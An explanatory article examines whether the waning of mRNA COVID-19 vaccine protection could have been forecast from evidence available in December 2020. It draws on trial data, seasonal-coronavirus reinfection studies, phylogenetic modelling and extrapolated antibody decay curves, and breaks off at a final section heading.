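# Could the waning of COVID-19 vaccine protection have been forecast from early data?

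## What was known about the length of protection when the vaccines were authorised

COVID-19 vaccines protect against the illness caused by the coronavirus SARS-CoV-2, which emerged in late 2019 and had killed more than 1.6 million people by mid-December 2020. The first two vaccines to reach the American public came from Pfizer, working with the German company BioNTech, and from Moderna. Both use messenger RNA (mRNA), genetic instructions that the recipient's cells follow to make the virus's spike protein, which attaches to human cells. The immune system responds to this protein, and part of that response persists and helps protect the person if they are later exposed to the virus.

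The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine for emergency use on 11 December 2020 and Moderna's a week later. Large trials had shown that both worked very well, but not how long protection would last, since nobody in the Pfizer trial was more than about 14 weeks past the second dose. Governments still had to order doses and companies had to decide whether to develop boosters, so people made forecasts. A fair judgement of those forecasts has to start from the evidence available to forecasters that December.

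### The two trials

Both companies ran trials that randomly assigned participants to receive the vaccine or a placebo injection, without telling them which they had been given. Participants who developed symptoms took a swab test, and an illness counted as a case of COVID-19 only if the test was positive. The figures below come from briefing documents that the FDA wrote for its outside advisers, who met on 10 December to discuss Pfizer's vaccine (FDA, 2020) and on 17 December to discuss Moderna's (FDA, 2020).

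| | Pfizer-BioNTech | Moderna |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | about 44,000, nearly all aged 16 or over | about 30,400, aged 18 or over |
| Doses | two of 30 µg, 21 days apart | two of 100 µg, one month apart |
| Counting of cases began | 7 days after the second dose | 14 days after the second dose |
| COVID-19 cases, vaccine v placebo | 8 v 162 | 11 v 185 |
| Efficacy (95% interval) | 95.0% (90.3 to 97.6) | 94.1% (89.3 to 96.8) |
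| Severe cases, vaccine v placebo | 1 v 3 | 0 v 30 |
| Median follow-up after the second dose | about 2 months | about 9 weeks |

Vaccine efficacy is the percentage by which vaccination lowers the rate of a stated outcome in a randomised trial:

efficacy = 1 − (rate in the vaccine group ÷ rate in the placebo group)

In the Pfizer trial, the vaccine group had 8 cases in 2,214 person-years of observation, or 3.6 per 1,000 person-years (one person-year is one person observed for a year, or two people for six months each). The placebo group had 162 cases in 2,222 person-years, or 72.9 per 1,000. Vaccinated people therefore fell ill at about a twentieth of the rate of the placebo group, which is an efficacy of 95%.

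The two months of follow-up were a minimum set by the FDA, whose October 2020 guidance asked for a median of at least two months after the last dose. This was partly for safety, since adverse reactions to vaccines generally begin within six weeks. The FDA also wrote that two months was the shortest period that could give "some confidence" that protection would be more than short-lived. Pfizer had enrolled about 30,000 people in its trial and then, months later, some 14,000 more, which brought the median for the whole group below two months. The FDA accepted the application because the 37,586 participants who had joined by 9 October did reach the two-month median.

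### Why month twelve stayed out of reach

The Pfizer vaccine's estimated efficacy of 95%, with an interval of 90.3 to 97.6, was precise for the period of observation. The vaccine group's 2,214 person-years came from 17,411 people, an average of about 46 days each. The interval describes how far chance could have moved the result over those days. It contains no information about protection at month twelve, because no participant had yet been followed that long.

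Two hypothetical vaccines could give nearly the same early trial results even if only one gave lasting protection. The first cuts the risk of COVID-19 by 95% permanently. With the second, vaccinated people start at 4% of the risk that unvaccinated people face, and this figure doubles every three months, reaching 64% after a year, when efficacy is only 36%. Yet over the first two months the relative risk averages about 5%, so a trial of either vaccine with 162 placebo cases would have about eight cases among vaccinated people. Splitting the results by month would hardly help. If the placebo cases were spread evenly over the two months, the second vaccine's trial would average 3.6 cases among vaccinated people in the first month and 4.6 in the second, a difference too small to show waning.

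The trial data would have shown a sudden collapse in protection. If efficacy had averaged only 70% in the second month, about 24 vaccinated participants would have fallen ill in that month alone, three times the number who did so in the whole period. The FDA looked at how cases had accumulated in the two groups and correctly found no evidence of waning over about two months, but this finding ruled out only very fast waning.

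Even within the window, some estimates rested on very few cases. By 7 November, Moderna's trial had recorded no cases among vaccinated people aged 65 and over and 15 among those of the same age in the placebo group, an efficacy of 100%. Two weeks later the counts were 4 and 29, and the FDA reported an efficacy of 86.4%, with an interval from 61.4% to 95.5%. Four cases are too few to estimate efficacy precisely, let alone its trend, so the drop isn't good evidence that protection waned in older people.

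### Antibodies, memory B cells and T cells

Antibody biology might have indicated how long protection would last, which the case counts could not show. Antibodies are proteins that attach to a particular target, here the virus's spike protein. Some, called neutralising antibodies, stop the virus from entering cells. Laboratories measure their strength as a neutralising titre, which is how far blood serum can be diluted and still block a set share of the virus, usually half. A titre of 400 means that serum diluted to one part in 400 still blocked that share. Antibody molecules break down within weeks, so the level in the blood depends on cells that keep making more. Many of these cells die soon after vaccination, but others, called long-lived plasma cells, usually settle in the bone marrow and can keep making antibodies for years.

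Memory B cells release little or no antibody themselves. When they meet the virus again, they multiply, and many of their descendants become antibody-producing cells within days. CD8 T cells kill infected cells, and CD4 T cells help both B cells and CD8 T cells respond.

Neutralising antibodies that are already present can prevent an infection. Memory B cells and T cells mostly act after infection has begun, and can limit it. Symptoms of COVID-19 appeared a median of about five days after infection, which leaves memory cells little time to prevent a sore throat or a fever. Severe illness usually develops later, when these cells may have had time to respond. One could therefore expect protection against infection to fall as antibody levels fell, and protection against severe disease to last longer.

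In 2020, the view that neutralising antibodies were the main means of protection was more an informed expectation than a finding about these vaccines in people. SPS's *Efficacy and Safety of the mRNA-1273 SARS-CoV-2 Vaccine* summarises, for the British health service, a journal editorial on the trial of mRNA-1273, Moderna's vaccine. The editorial cited evidence from vaccinated monkeys, in which neutralising antibodies seemed to be the main means of protection and CD8 T cells could add to it. Its only evidence on duration was that, in an early trial, neutralising antibodies were still present three months after the second dose.

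### Which loss, and of which protection

Vaccine protection can fall for two separate reasons. Waning is the decline in protection against an unchanged virus as time passes after vaccination. Immune escape is the loss of protection that occurs when the virus changes and antibodies against the old spike protein bind poorly to the new one. Escape can reduce protection even in someone whose antibody level has stayed the same for a year.

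In everyday data the two are hard to tell apart, because both show up as more breakthrough infections (infections in vaccinated people) over time. One remedy is to compare people vaccinated in January with people vaccinated in April, over the same weeks and in the same places. Both groups face the same virus, so if they are otherwise alike, a difference in their infection rates points to waning.

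The outcome matters as much as the cause. Infection includes cases without symptoms, but the two trials mainly counted symptomatic disease, so forecasters had no good starting value for protection against infection, let alone a rate of decline. The Pfizer trial defined severe disease as a confirmed case with at least one further sign: markedly abnormal breathing, pulse or blood oxygen at rest; respiratory failure; shock; serious kidney, liver or neurological trouble; admission to intensive care; or death.

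The two trials differed sharply in their evidence on severe disease. Pfizer's had 1 severe case in the vaccine group and 3 in the placebo group, which gives an efficacy of 66.4%. The interval ran from −124.8 to 96.3, too wide to show whether the vaccine protected against severe disease. Counting from the first dose, there were 1 and 9 cases, and the FDA thought that this did suggest protection. Moderna's evidence was far stronger, with no severe cases in the vaccine group and 30 in the placebo group, although 21 of the 30 qualified through low blood oxygen alone and only 9 went to hospital. The FDA also described a vaccinated participant over 65 who was admitted to hospital with low oxygen two months after the second dose. An outside laboratory had found the virus, but the hospital swab was negative and the case was not counted. Pink Sheet, a trade publication on drug regulation, reported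 that some FDA advisers had wanted the agency to push harder in October for severe disease as a primary end point, meaning a main outcome that a trial is designed to measure.

Later data show that protection waned much more against symptomatic disease than against severe disease. Hatzakis, Karabinis and colleagues (2022), in *Modelling SARS-CoV-2 Binding Antibody Waning 8 Months after BNT162b2 Vaccination* (BNT162b2 is the Pfizer vaccine), cite an analysis of four vaccines. Between one and six months after full vaccination, effectiveness (protection among people vaccinated outside a trial) fell by about 25 percentage points against symptomatic disease and by 8 against severe disease. A forecast of lasting protection could therefore be roughly right for severe disease but badly wrong for symptomatic disease.

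### What regulators and investigators said

In both briefings the FDA acknowledged that it was "not possible to assess sustained efficacy over a period longer than 2 months". It listed changes in the virus, including spike mutations, and protection against asymptomatic infection as separate gaps in knowledge. It also expected more evidence on waning for a full licence than for emergency authorisation. Pfizer's investigators wrote in December 2020 that the duration of protection remained to be determined.

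Comparison with a placebo group was the best way to measure how long protection lasted, but it was expected to end soon. The trials were meant to follow participants for two years, but few people would agree to stay on placebo that long once an effective vaccine was available. Pfizer proposed to vaccinate placebo recipients as they became eligible under public recommendations, and the rest after six months. Moderna expected many requests for vaccination from its participants, about a quarter of whom were health workers. The FDA did not consider authorisation alone a reason to end blinded follow-up.

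According to the FDA minutes of the 17 December meeting, advisers asked for data on waning and disagreed about how to get them. Some favoured a blinded crossover, in which placebo recipients get the vaccine, vaccine recipients get a placebo, and nobody learns the order. This gives up the unvaccinated comparison but keeps a randomised one between early and late vaccination, which reveals waning. The review *SARS-CoV-2 mRNA Vaccines* therefore slightly overstates the problem when it describes long-term double-blind study as impossible once the placebo group has had the vaccine. Results beyond two months from Pfizer's trial first appeared in *Safety and Efficacy of the BNT162b2 mRNA Covid-19 Vaccine through 6 Months* (2021).

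### What a forecast needed

Anyone who wanted a figure for month twelve in December 2020 had to supply four things from outside the trials' case counts.

A forecast first needed the rate of antibody decline, which a single half-life (the time a level takes to fall by half) does not fully describe. Hatzakis and colleagues later measured spike-binding antibodies in 97 Greek hospital workers over eight months and fitted three types of curve to the same 388 blood samples. Depending on the curve, the level had halved about 10, 32 or 49 days after its peak. A forecaster with only three months of data had even more freedom in choosing a curve, and that choice could determine the forecast.

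Forecasting efficacy from antibody levels over time requires a correlate of protection, a measurable immune response that predicts how well a person or group is protected. Finding one means comparing vaccinated people who fell ill with those who did not. In Pfizer's trial, eight vaccinated people fell ill, which the investigators judged too few. Without a correlate, a tenfold fall in antibody might mean a large loss of protection or almost none, depending on how far above the necessary level people had started.

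The trials had tested the vaccines against the viruses circulating between late July and November 2020. Antibody measurements from that period could not show which mutations would spread later, so any forecast of protection had to assume how the virus would change.

Before calculating anything, a forecaster also had to choose whether to predict protection against infection, symptomatic disease or severe disease, because protection against each had a different starting point in the trial data and relied on a different mix of antibodies, memory B cells and T cells.

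## Predicting from other coronaviruses

Forecasters who lacked long-term data on SARS-CoV-2 could use data on the six other coronaviruses that infect people. Four of them, 229E, NL63, OC43 and HKU1, circulate every winter and usually cause only colds. The viruses behind SARS, which spread in 2002 and 2003, and MERS, which appeared in 2012, are far more dangerous but never became established in humans. If immunity to SARS-CoV-2 resembled immunity to these viruses, forecasters could estimate how long it would last without waiting for vaccine data.

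*The dynamics of humoral immune responses following SARS-CoV-2 infection* (Kellam and Barclay, May 2020) reviewed the evidence on the six other human coronaviruses. It found signs that protection against seasonal coronaviruses declines over about a year, and that SARS and MERS patients had little antibody left after two or three years.

### Infecting volunteers twice

The most direct evidence came from the Common Cold Unit in Salisbury, England. Callow, Parry and colleagues inoculated 15 volunteers there with 229E (*The time course of the immune response to experimental coronavirus infection*, 1990). Ten became infected, and eight of these developed colds. The other five had started with more antibody, presumably from earlier infections. In the infected group, antibody levels began to rise after a week, peaked about a week later and then slowly fell. A year later they were only slightly above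 their starting level.

The team then gave the volunteers the same virus again. *A systematic review of antibody mediated immunity to coronaviruses* (Huang, Garcia-Carreras and colleagues, 2020) reports that six of the nine returning volunteers who had caught it the first time caught it again. None of the six had a cold, and they shed virus for an average of two days, compared with 5.6 days the first time. All five volunteers who had escaped the first infection caught the virus this time.

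Since the virus was the same both times, immune escape cannot explain these reinfections. Protection against infection had waned within a year, but protection against illness largely remained. The illness in this experiment was a cold, so the experiment could not measure protection against severe disease.

The numbers were also tiny. Six out of nine is compatible with a true reinfection rate anywhere from about 30% to 93%. But in an earlier experiment, the virologist Sylvia Reed re-exposed six volunteers to the same 229E strain after 8 to 12 months, and none caught it. Chance alone would produce a gap this wide between the two experiments only about 3% of the time, so something else probably differed. Kellam and Barclay suggest that Reed's volunteers may have had stronger infections at first, and so started with more antibody. Reed also exposed volunteers to related strains of 229E, and only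 5 of 12 resisted infection, which suggests that changes in the virus mattered as well.

### Reinfection outside the laboratory

Researchers in Amsterdam tested stored blood that ten men had given every three to six months, in some cases for more than 25 years. They counted each sharp rise in antibodies against a seasonal coronavirus as an infection, and found 101 infections. Reinfection with the same virus came after six months at the earliest and often at 12 months. *Estimating the duration of seropositivity of human seasonal coronaviruses using seroprevalence studies* (Rees, Waterlow and colleagues, 2021) gives the median as 30 months. In September 2020 the US National Institutes of Health cited the Amsterdam work in *Study Finds People Have Short-Lived Immunity to Seasonal Coronaviruses* and urged caution about long-term immunity from either infection or vaccination.

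The interval between infections can be longer than the period of immunity. Someone who loses all protection after six months stays well until they are next exposed to the virus, which may take another year or two. Rees and colleagues warn that none of these studies measured how often people were exposed. The Amsterdam blood tests also could not show whether a man had caught the same strain twice or a changed one.

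Two other studies seemed to conflict, but their results are compatible if protection against illness outlasts protection against infection. In Kenya, about a fifth of people infected with NL63 caught it again within six months, mostly with less virus and fewer symptoms. The review *Waning antibody responses in COVID-19* reports that the reinfecting strains did not differ genetically from the earlier ones, which suggests that immunity had waned. In England's Flu Watch study, none of 216 people with a confirmed seasonal coronavirus infection caught the same virus twice, although eight caught a different one. But Flu Watch tested swabs taken during respiratory illness, so it would have missed reinfections like those in Salisbury, where nobody fell ill.

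Mathematical models fitted to such data gave very different estimates of how long immunity lasts. Kellam and Barclay cite an estimate of 45 weeks from a model of OC43 and HKU1 in the United States. In *How immunity from and interaction with seasonal coronaviruses can shape SARS-CoV-2 epidemiology*, Waterlow, van Leeuwen and colleagues (2021) fitted a model to positive tests in England and Wales and estimated 7.8 years, or 4.4 years if they left out the first year of data. They argued that immunity lasting under a year would require far more infections than surveillance had found.

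Rees and colleagues show why the answers could differ so much. They used surveys of how many people at each age had antibodies to seasonal coronaviruses. In the simplest version of their model, the share of adults with antibodies settles at

share with antibodies = rate of gaining them ÷ (rate of gaining them + rate of losing them)

Doubling both the infection rate and the rate of antibody loss leaves this share unchanged. Frequent infection with fast antibody loss therefore looks much like rare infection with slow loss, and only the data on young children help to tell them apart. Rees and colleagues estimated that antibodies lasted 3.8 years when they assumed that infection was fairly infrequent, but 0.9 years under looser assumptions.

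### From a family tree to a reinfection date

A group led by Jeffrey Townsend at Yale made the most systematic attempt to use these data to forecast immunity to SARS-CoV-2. *The durability of immunity against reinfection by SARS-CoV-2* (Townsend, Hassler and colleagues, 2021) came out in October 2021, but the antibody and reinfection data behind its main analysis had appeared by the end of 2020, so someone could have made much the same calculation when the FDA authorised the first vaccines.

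They first built a family tree of coronaviruses by comparing three genes from 177 genomes. Among the other coronaviruses that infect people, the SARS virus was the closest relative of SARS-CoV-2, followed by the MERS virus and then the seasonal coronaviruses.

Next they described how antibody falls after infection with each virus. Laboratories use different scales, so the team set each virus's peak at 1 and fitted the curve

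antibody level after t days = ω + (1 − ω) × e^(−λt)

ω is the baseline at which the antibody level settles, and λ sets how fast it gets there. The team took the baseline for seasonal viruses from the Amsterdam men. Nobody had yet followed SARS-CoV-2 patients long enough to see a baseline, and the main data covered only 125 days after diagnosis, so the team estimated it from the tree. They assumed that a trait drifts randomly as viruses evolve, and so gave more weight to close relatives, which tend to have similar values. On this basis, the gap between the antibody level and its baseline halved every 148 to 185 days for SARS-CoV-2 and every 109 to 164 days for OC43.

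The third step linked antibody to risk. Using the Amsterdam infections, the team fitted a formula for each of three seasonal viruses (HKU1 had too few data):

daily probability of infection = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−(a + b × antibody level)))

The numbers a and b determine how high the risk is and how steeply it rises as antibody levels fall. There were no comparable data for SARS-CoV-2, so the team again estimated its a and b from the tree.

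Finally, they multiplied the daily probabilities of escaping infection to get the probability of escaping it over a longer period. They calculated that 5% of people would be reinfected within 3 months of their antibody peak, half within 16 months and 95% within 5.1 years. For the seasonal viruses, reaching 5% would take 15 to 31 months.

Each step of the method is explicit and can be checked, but the third relies on very little data. The link between antibody level and infection came from ten men and covered three viruses, and the method used the evolutionary tree to extrapolate from those three to SARS-CoV-2. The estimated risk of infection at a given antibody level was higher for SARS-CoV-2, which is partly why the method forecast that it would reinfect people sooner than the seasonal coronaviruses do. That estimate did not use any observed reinfections with SARS-CoV-2.

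### Extending the forecast to vaccines

Townsend, Hassler and colleagues (2022) applied the method to four vaccines in *The durability of natural infection and vaccine-induced immunity against future infection*. These were the two mRNA vaccines and those from AstraZeneca and Johnson & Johnson, which use a harmless virus to carry the gene for the spike protein. They compared each vaccine's peak antibody level with the peak after infection, then assumed that antibody fell as it does after infection and that a given level gave the same protection whether it came from vaccination or infection.

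| | Peak antibody (infection = 1) | Time until 5% are infected | Median time to infection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier infection, no vaccine | 1.0 | 144 days | 21.5 months |
| Pfizer-BioNTech | 1.5 | 351 days | 29.6 months |
| Moderna | 1.5 | 353 days | 29.6 months |
| AstraZeneca | 1.1 | 154 days | 22.4 months |
| Johnson & Johnson | 0.9 | 133 days | 20.5 months |

In effect, the model puts everyone on the same downward curve, but recipients of mRNA vaccines reach each point seven or eight months later than people with an earlier infection. The median for the previously infected was 16 months in the 2021 paper and rose to 21.5 after the team changed the antibody data, in part by dropping some Amsterdam readings that might have reflected a different coronavirus. That 5.5-month increase is about two-thirds of the predicted advantage of an mRNA vaccine over infection.

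All these times assume that the virus circulates as seasonal coronaviruses do. Townsend told Yale Daily News (*COVID-19 reinfection is likely among unvaccinated individuals, Yale study finds*) that this meant a world where everyone had been either infected or vaccinated. According to the 2022 paper, infections would come sooner in an uncontrolled pandemic and later under lockdown.

This makes the times hard to compare with vaccine efficacy. At the rate seen in the Pfizer trial's placebo group, unvaccinated people would take about 257 days to reach a 5% risk of symptomatic COVID-19. A forecast that 5% of vaccinated people will be infected within 351 days could therefore reflect strong or weak protection, depending on how common the virus is.

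The treatment of viral change is less convincing. Townsend and colleagues argue that their method already allows for it, because seasonal coronaviruses were evolving while the Amsterdam men were catching them. That is reasonable if SARS-CoV-2 evolves at a similar pace. The team then replaced the original virus in the tree with the Alpha, Beta, Delta and Omicron variants, and the predicted medians did not change. This result was almost inevitable, because the tree measures overall genetic distance, and all the variants are close to the original virus compared with a different species such as OC43. A few dozen changes in the spike protein barely change a variant's position on the tree, yet they can stop most existing antibodies from working. The same paper notes that the vaccines' antibodies neutralised Delta and Omicron much less well than the original virus.

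### How the forecasts fared

Townsend and colleagues report two close matches between their 2021 forecast and later data. They predicted that 18% of people would be reinfected by about 270 days, and one study found 18% at 275 to 300 days. They predicted 34% by about 450 days, and a study of health workers in New Delhi found 34% at 420 to 480 days.

These matches are weaker than they look, and their agreement to the percentage point must be partly luck. The 18% came from a study that linked reinfection to unstable housing, so its participants' exposure may have been unusual. The 34% was for infections after vaccination with an Indian vaccine, whereas the forecast was for reinfection in people who had recovered from COVID-19. Both studies also took place during the pandemic, while the forecast assumed the virus was endemic.

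As broadly predicted, protection against infection was short-lived and reinfection became common. Lewis, Ciupe and Sajadi (2025), in *Unveiling an Immunological Mystery*, conclude that the rapid loss of protection against infection followed the pattern of seasonal coronaviruses, while protection against disease and death appeared durable. The Salisbury volunteers had shown the same difference, though less markedly. *Quantifying transmission and immunity dynamics of multiple SARS-CoV-2 variants*, a modelling study of Columbus, Ohio, found that immunity from vaccination and from infection waned at similar rates, as the 2022 forecast had assumed.

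The specific dates were a less accurate guide to vaccinated people's experience. Someone vaccinated in early 2021 who relied on the median of 29.6 months would have expected to avoid infection until the second half of 2023, but Omicron arrived in late 2021 and spread widely among vaccinated people. The forecast depended on steady circulation and gradual viral change, and neither condition held.

### Which comparison was justified in 2020?

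The comparison with measles was much more hopeful. Lewis and colleagues cite a study that followed 45 people for up to 26 years and estimated the half-life of measles antibody at about 200 years. Vaccines against measles, rubella, yellow fever and hepatitis A all protect for more than 20 years. Townsend and colleagues called the comparison with measles a false equivalence, because the measles virus is only distantly related to coronaviruses.

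A vaccine's durability might depend more on how it is made than on the virus it targets, so the virus's distant ancestry alone is not enough to forecast how long protection will last. Other vaccines weren't a clear guide either. Those against polio, diphtheria and tetanus protect for 5 to 20 years, and those against cholera and rotavirus for less than five. Lewis and colleagues found no single property that predicted which group a vaccine would fall into, though the difference probably depends on how many long-lived plasma cells each one produces. Regulators had never licensed an mRNA vaccine before, so there was no record of how long that type protects.

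Of the coronaviruses available for comparison, the SARS virus was the closest relative of SARS-CoV-2. Its spike protein is 76% similar to that of SARS-CoV-2, according to Huang and colleagues, compared with 35% for MERS. Some of the evidence on immunity to SARS was encouraging. Waterlow and colleagues cite a study that found T cells against the virus 11 years after infection, and Kellam and Barclay report that 17 of 19 recovered patients still had neutralising activity after three years, though it had roughly halved. But SARS had stopped spreading, so nobody could observe whether these people would resist reinfection. The surviving T cells were also a better reason to expect lasting protection against severe disease than against infection.

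The four seasonal coronaviruses were more distant relatives of SARS-CoV-2, but they were the only ones for which researchers had repeatedly observed reinfection. All four reinfect people, although they belong to two separate branches of the family. It was therefore reasonable to expect SARS-CoV-2 to do the same unless there was specific evidence against it.

There were still good reasons to expect a vaccine to protect better than a past cold. Seasonal coronaviruses mostly cause mild infections of the nose and throat, which may provoke a weak immune response. In the MERS studies that Huang and colleagues pooled, all eight patients with severe illness still had detectable antibody after a year, compared with 8 of 12 with mild illness. A vaccine that produced a strong response might likewise protect for longer. Relying too heavily on colds could also make a forecaster too pessimistic about vaccines.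 *Certainty of success*, a May 2020 article on the prospects for coronavirus vaccines, cites a study in Michigan in which more than 80% of symptomatic OC43 reinfections occurred in people who already had neutralising antibodies. Taken at face value, that result gave little reason to expect a vaccine to be 95% effective.

In December 2020, a forecaster had good reason to expect protection against infection to fade within a few years, and to reject measles as a guide to how long that protection would last. But governments ordering doses had to know whether boosters would be needed after nine months or after four years, and the same evidence could not show this.

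## Extending the antibody curves of 33 Moderna volunteers

Blood samples from vaccinated people could give a more direct answer than comparisons with other coronaviruses. Moderna's first human trial, which tested several doses, enrolled volunteers between March and June 2020, so its antibody records ran months ahead of the large trial's. A forecast based on those records required extending the antibody curve past the last sample and deciding what level was enough for protection.

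### Three months of data and hopes of a year

Widge, Rouphael and colleagues (2020), in *Durability of Responses after SARS-CoV-2 mRNA-1273 Vaccination*, followed 34 volunteers for 90 days after their second 100 µg injection, the same dose as in the large trial. Average antibody levels were still above the median of 41 recovered patients, who had typically given blood about a month after diagnosis. The trade publication Fierce Biotech reported in December 2020 that antibody levels had declined only slightly, which raised hopes of a year's protection. Analysts at the investment bank Jefferies thought protection against symptomatic disease could last at least six months, "though unclear", and that an annual booster "would seem good".

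The decline was larger than "slightly" suggests. Averages published later for the same group show that spike-binding antibody fell nearly fourfold and neutralising antibody more than halved between two weeks and three months after the second dose. The comparison with recovered patients was also less reassuring than it sounded, because nobody knew how much antibody a recovered patient needed to avoid a second infection.

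### Six months, measured three ways

In April 2021, Doria-Rose, Suthar and colleagues extended the record to day 209 in *Antibody Persistence through 6 Months after the Second Dose of mRNA-1273 Vaccine*. They counted days from the first injection, and the second was on day 29, so day 209 was 180 days after the second dose. They had results at that point for 33 people: 15 aged 18 to 55, nine aged 56 to 70 and nine aged 71 or over.

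The researchers ran three tests on the volunteers' blood. One measured antibodies that bind to the receptor-binding domain, the part of the spike that attaches to human cells. The other two measured how well the blood neutralised live SARS-CoV-2 and a pseudovirus, a harmless virus carrying the coronavirus's spike. The table gives geometric means, which suit quantities that vary by multiples.

| Test | Everyone, day 43 | Everyone, day 119 | Everyone, day 209 | Ages 18–55, day 209 | Ages 56–70, day 209 | Ages 71+, day 209 |
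|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binding | 700,636 | 186,308 | 70,000 | 92,451 | 62,424 | 49,373 |
| Pseudovirus | 358 | 153 | 67 | 80 | 57 | 59 |
| Live virus | 1,226 | 679 | 236 | 406 | 171 | 131 |

Titres from different tests are on different scales, so only the changes within a row are meaningful. Between days 43 and 209, binding antibody fell tenfold and both kinds of neutralising titre fell about fivefold. Every volunteer still had detectable neutralising antibody in the live-virus test, and nearly all did in the pseudovirus test. Doria-Rose and colleagues described antibody activity as still high in all age groups, though in the live-virus test the two older groups had less than half the titre of the youngest. They also said nobody yet knew which test or titre best tracked protection.

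### Two curves through the same points

In the letter's *Supplementary Appendix* (2021), Doria-Rose, Suthar and Makowski fitted two formulas to the results from day 43 onwards. The first describes exponential decline:

log₁₀(titre) = α + β × day

Here α sets the starting height of the curve and β sets how fast it falls. For pseudovirus neutralisation, β was −0.00439, so the titre drops by about 1% a day for as long as the formula holds. The half-life is log₁₀(0.5) ÷ β, or 69 days.

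The other formula is a power law:

log₁₀(titre) = α + β × log₁₀(day − 29)

The power-law model has the same two adjustable numbers but uses the logarithm of time since the second dose. With the fitted β of −0.646, the titre drops by 36% whenever the time since the second dose doubles. Each doubling takes twice as long as the one before, so the decline keeps slowing.

Decline slows over time under a power law, so the curve has no single half-life. The 173 days that Doria-Rose and colleagues report is how long the titre would take to halve from day 119. On the same curve, halving would take 27 days from day 43 and 346 days from day 209. Some researchers instead calculate how long halving would take if the rate of decline on a given day continued, which would give a half-life of 97 days at day 119. The 173 days is not directly comparable with the 69-day half-life from the exponential model,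 because it also depends on the choice of day 119.

The two curves differ little over the period with data. Both fall a little over fivefold between days 43 and 209, which matches the measurements. They diverge when extended to a year, as these calculations for pseudovirus neutralisation show.

| Period | Measured fall | Exponential | Power law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day 43 to 57 | 1.2-fold | 1.2-fold | 1.6-fold |
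| Day 57 to 119 | 1.9-fold | 1.9-fold | 2.1-fold |
| Day 119 to 209 | 2.3-fold | 2.5-fold | 1.6-fold |
| Day 119 to 365 | – | 12-fold | 2.3-fold |

Starting from the measured titre of 153 at day 119, the exponential curve gives a titre of about 13 at one year, and the power law gives about 65. A titre of 13 is below the pseudovirus test's detection limit of 20. Depending on the curve, the same 33 people could have no measurable neutralising antibody at one year, or about as much as they had at six months.

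### The correction

Doria-Rose and colleagues chose between the curves using a score called AICc, where lower is better. The score falls as the fit improves and rises with extra adjustable numbers. These curves have equally many adjustable numbers, so the comparison depends only on fit.

In a letter published online on 6 April 2021, Doria-Rose and colleagues reported that an exponential decay model best fitted the binding antibody data and a power-law model best fitted the neutralising antibody data. In the final version, published in the journal's 10 June issue, they swapped the two models but left the half-lives unchanged.

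The final text is correct. The appendix, updated on 12 May, gives the exponential score minus the power-law score, so a positive number favours the power law. The difference was +8.8 for binding, −8.7 for pseudovirus neutralisation and −28.8 for live-virus neutralisation. Misreading the sign would produce exactly the April wording.

In the table above, the exponential curve is also at least as close as the power law to the measured fall in pseudovirus titre in every period. The live-virus titre fell faster over time, with a half-life of about 89 days up to day 119 and 59 days after it, whereas a power law describes a decline that slows. The decline in binding antibody did slow, from a half-life of about 20 days just after the peak to 64 days in the final three months.

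The correction made a large difference to forecasts. Neutralising antibody was the measure most people thought relevant to protection, and a reader of the April version would have chosen the slow power-law curve for it. Extended from the average of 67 at day 209, that curve reaches the detection limit around day 1,200, more than three years after the first injection. The exponential curve reaches it around day 329. For binding antibody, the correction instead slowed the expected decline between day 209 and day 365, from eightfold to less than twofold.

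Even the corrected result was less certain than it looked. When Doria-Rose and colleagues fitted the pseudovirus results separately by age, the power law fitted better in the youngest (+3.1) and oldest (+12.7) groups, and the exponential fitted better only in the middle group (−5.1). With nine to 15 people in each group and four sampling days per person, the data were too sparse to establish the shape of the curve within the first seven months, and were even weaker evidence about the following five.

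### "Over a year of protection"

In May 2021 Luo, Hu and Letterio used these averages to forecast how long the Moderna vaccine would last. As in the corrected letter, they used a power law for binding antibody and exponential decline for neutralisation. They then calculated when each curve would cross a threshold, counting all times from the first injection.

| Test | Threshold | Day reached (95% interval) |
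|---|---|---|
| Binding | the level on day 15, two weeks after one dose | 411 (304 to 519) |
| Pseudovirus | detection limit, titre of 20 | 327 (307 to 372) |
| Live virus | detection limit, titre of 20 | 461 (416 to 512) |

They then adjusted the pseudovirus curve for four variants, using other laboratories' measurements of how much worse vaccinated people's blood was at neutralising each one. Average titres would reach the limit on day 309 for Alpha, 258 for Epsilon (a variant first found in California), 202 for Gamma and 100 for Beta. They concluded that two doses could give "over a year of protection" against the original strain. They recommended considering a booster after a year, and one matched to the new variants if resistant ones such as Beta became more common.

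The formulas fitted the averages almost perfectly, with R² values (the share of variation that a curve accounts for) between 0.987 and 0.997. This is weak evidence for the formulas, because each neutralisation curve had two adjustable numbers and was fitted to averages from only four sampling days, or three for live virus. Almost any smoothly declining curve would have fitted well. The intervals in the table are too narrow because they were calculated as if the shape of the curve were known. Switching the pseudovirus curve to a power law would have moved its date by more than two years, far outside its interval of 307 to 372 days.

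### Does detectable antibody mean protection?

The detection limit depends on the laboratory test. The pseudovirus and live-virus tests were run on the same volunteers, but their antibody would become undetectable on day 327 by one test and day 461 by the other. The date when antibody becomes undetectable therefore can't be assumed to be the date when protection ends.

Luo, Hu and Letterio saw part of this problem. They noted that neutralising titres were close to the detection limit on days 15 and 29, before the second dose, although a single dose appeared to be 92.1% effective. They inferred that antibody levels too low for these tests to detect might still protect people. They could therefore forecast more than a year of protection even though one of their three dates fell short of a year.

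Their binding threshold depends on the same reasoning. If people were about 92% protected two weeks after one dose, anyone whose antibody level was still above the day-15 level should be at least as well protected. But on day 15 antibody levels were still rising, from an average of 30,582 that day to 65,852 two weeks later. A person exposed to the virus then would already have had an immune response under way, while someone whose antibody had fallen to the same level a year later would have to restart one from memory cells. The 92.1% figure could also describe only a short period, because most trial participants had their second dose after a month.

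Later evidence from the large Moderna trial gave less support to the idea that people with undetectable antibody were still protected. Anderson, Jackson and colleagues (2022), in *Safety and Immunogenicity of a Third Dose of SARS-CoV-2 mRNA Vaccine*, cite an analysis in which efficacy was 51% (interval −51% to 83%) among people with no detectable pseudovirus neutralisation four weeks after the second dose. These people may have had considerable protection or none. Either way, the day a person's titre falls below 20 does not mark the end of protection. Estimating when protection ends requires a curve linking titre to efficacy, which Luo, Hu and Letterio did not have.

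The average also doesn't show how many people fall below the detection limit early. *Durability of mRNA-1273 vaccine–induced antibodies against SARS-CoV-2 variants* (Pegu, O'Connell and colleagues, 2021) reports tests on blood from 24 of the trial's volunteers, eight from each age group. By day 209, four months before the average was projected to reach the limit, 12% of them had no detectable pseudovirus neutralisation of the original strain.

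### A check on the Beta forecast

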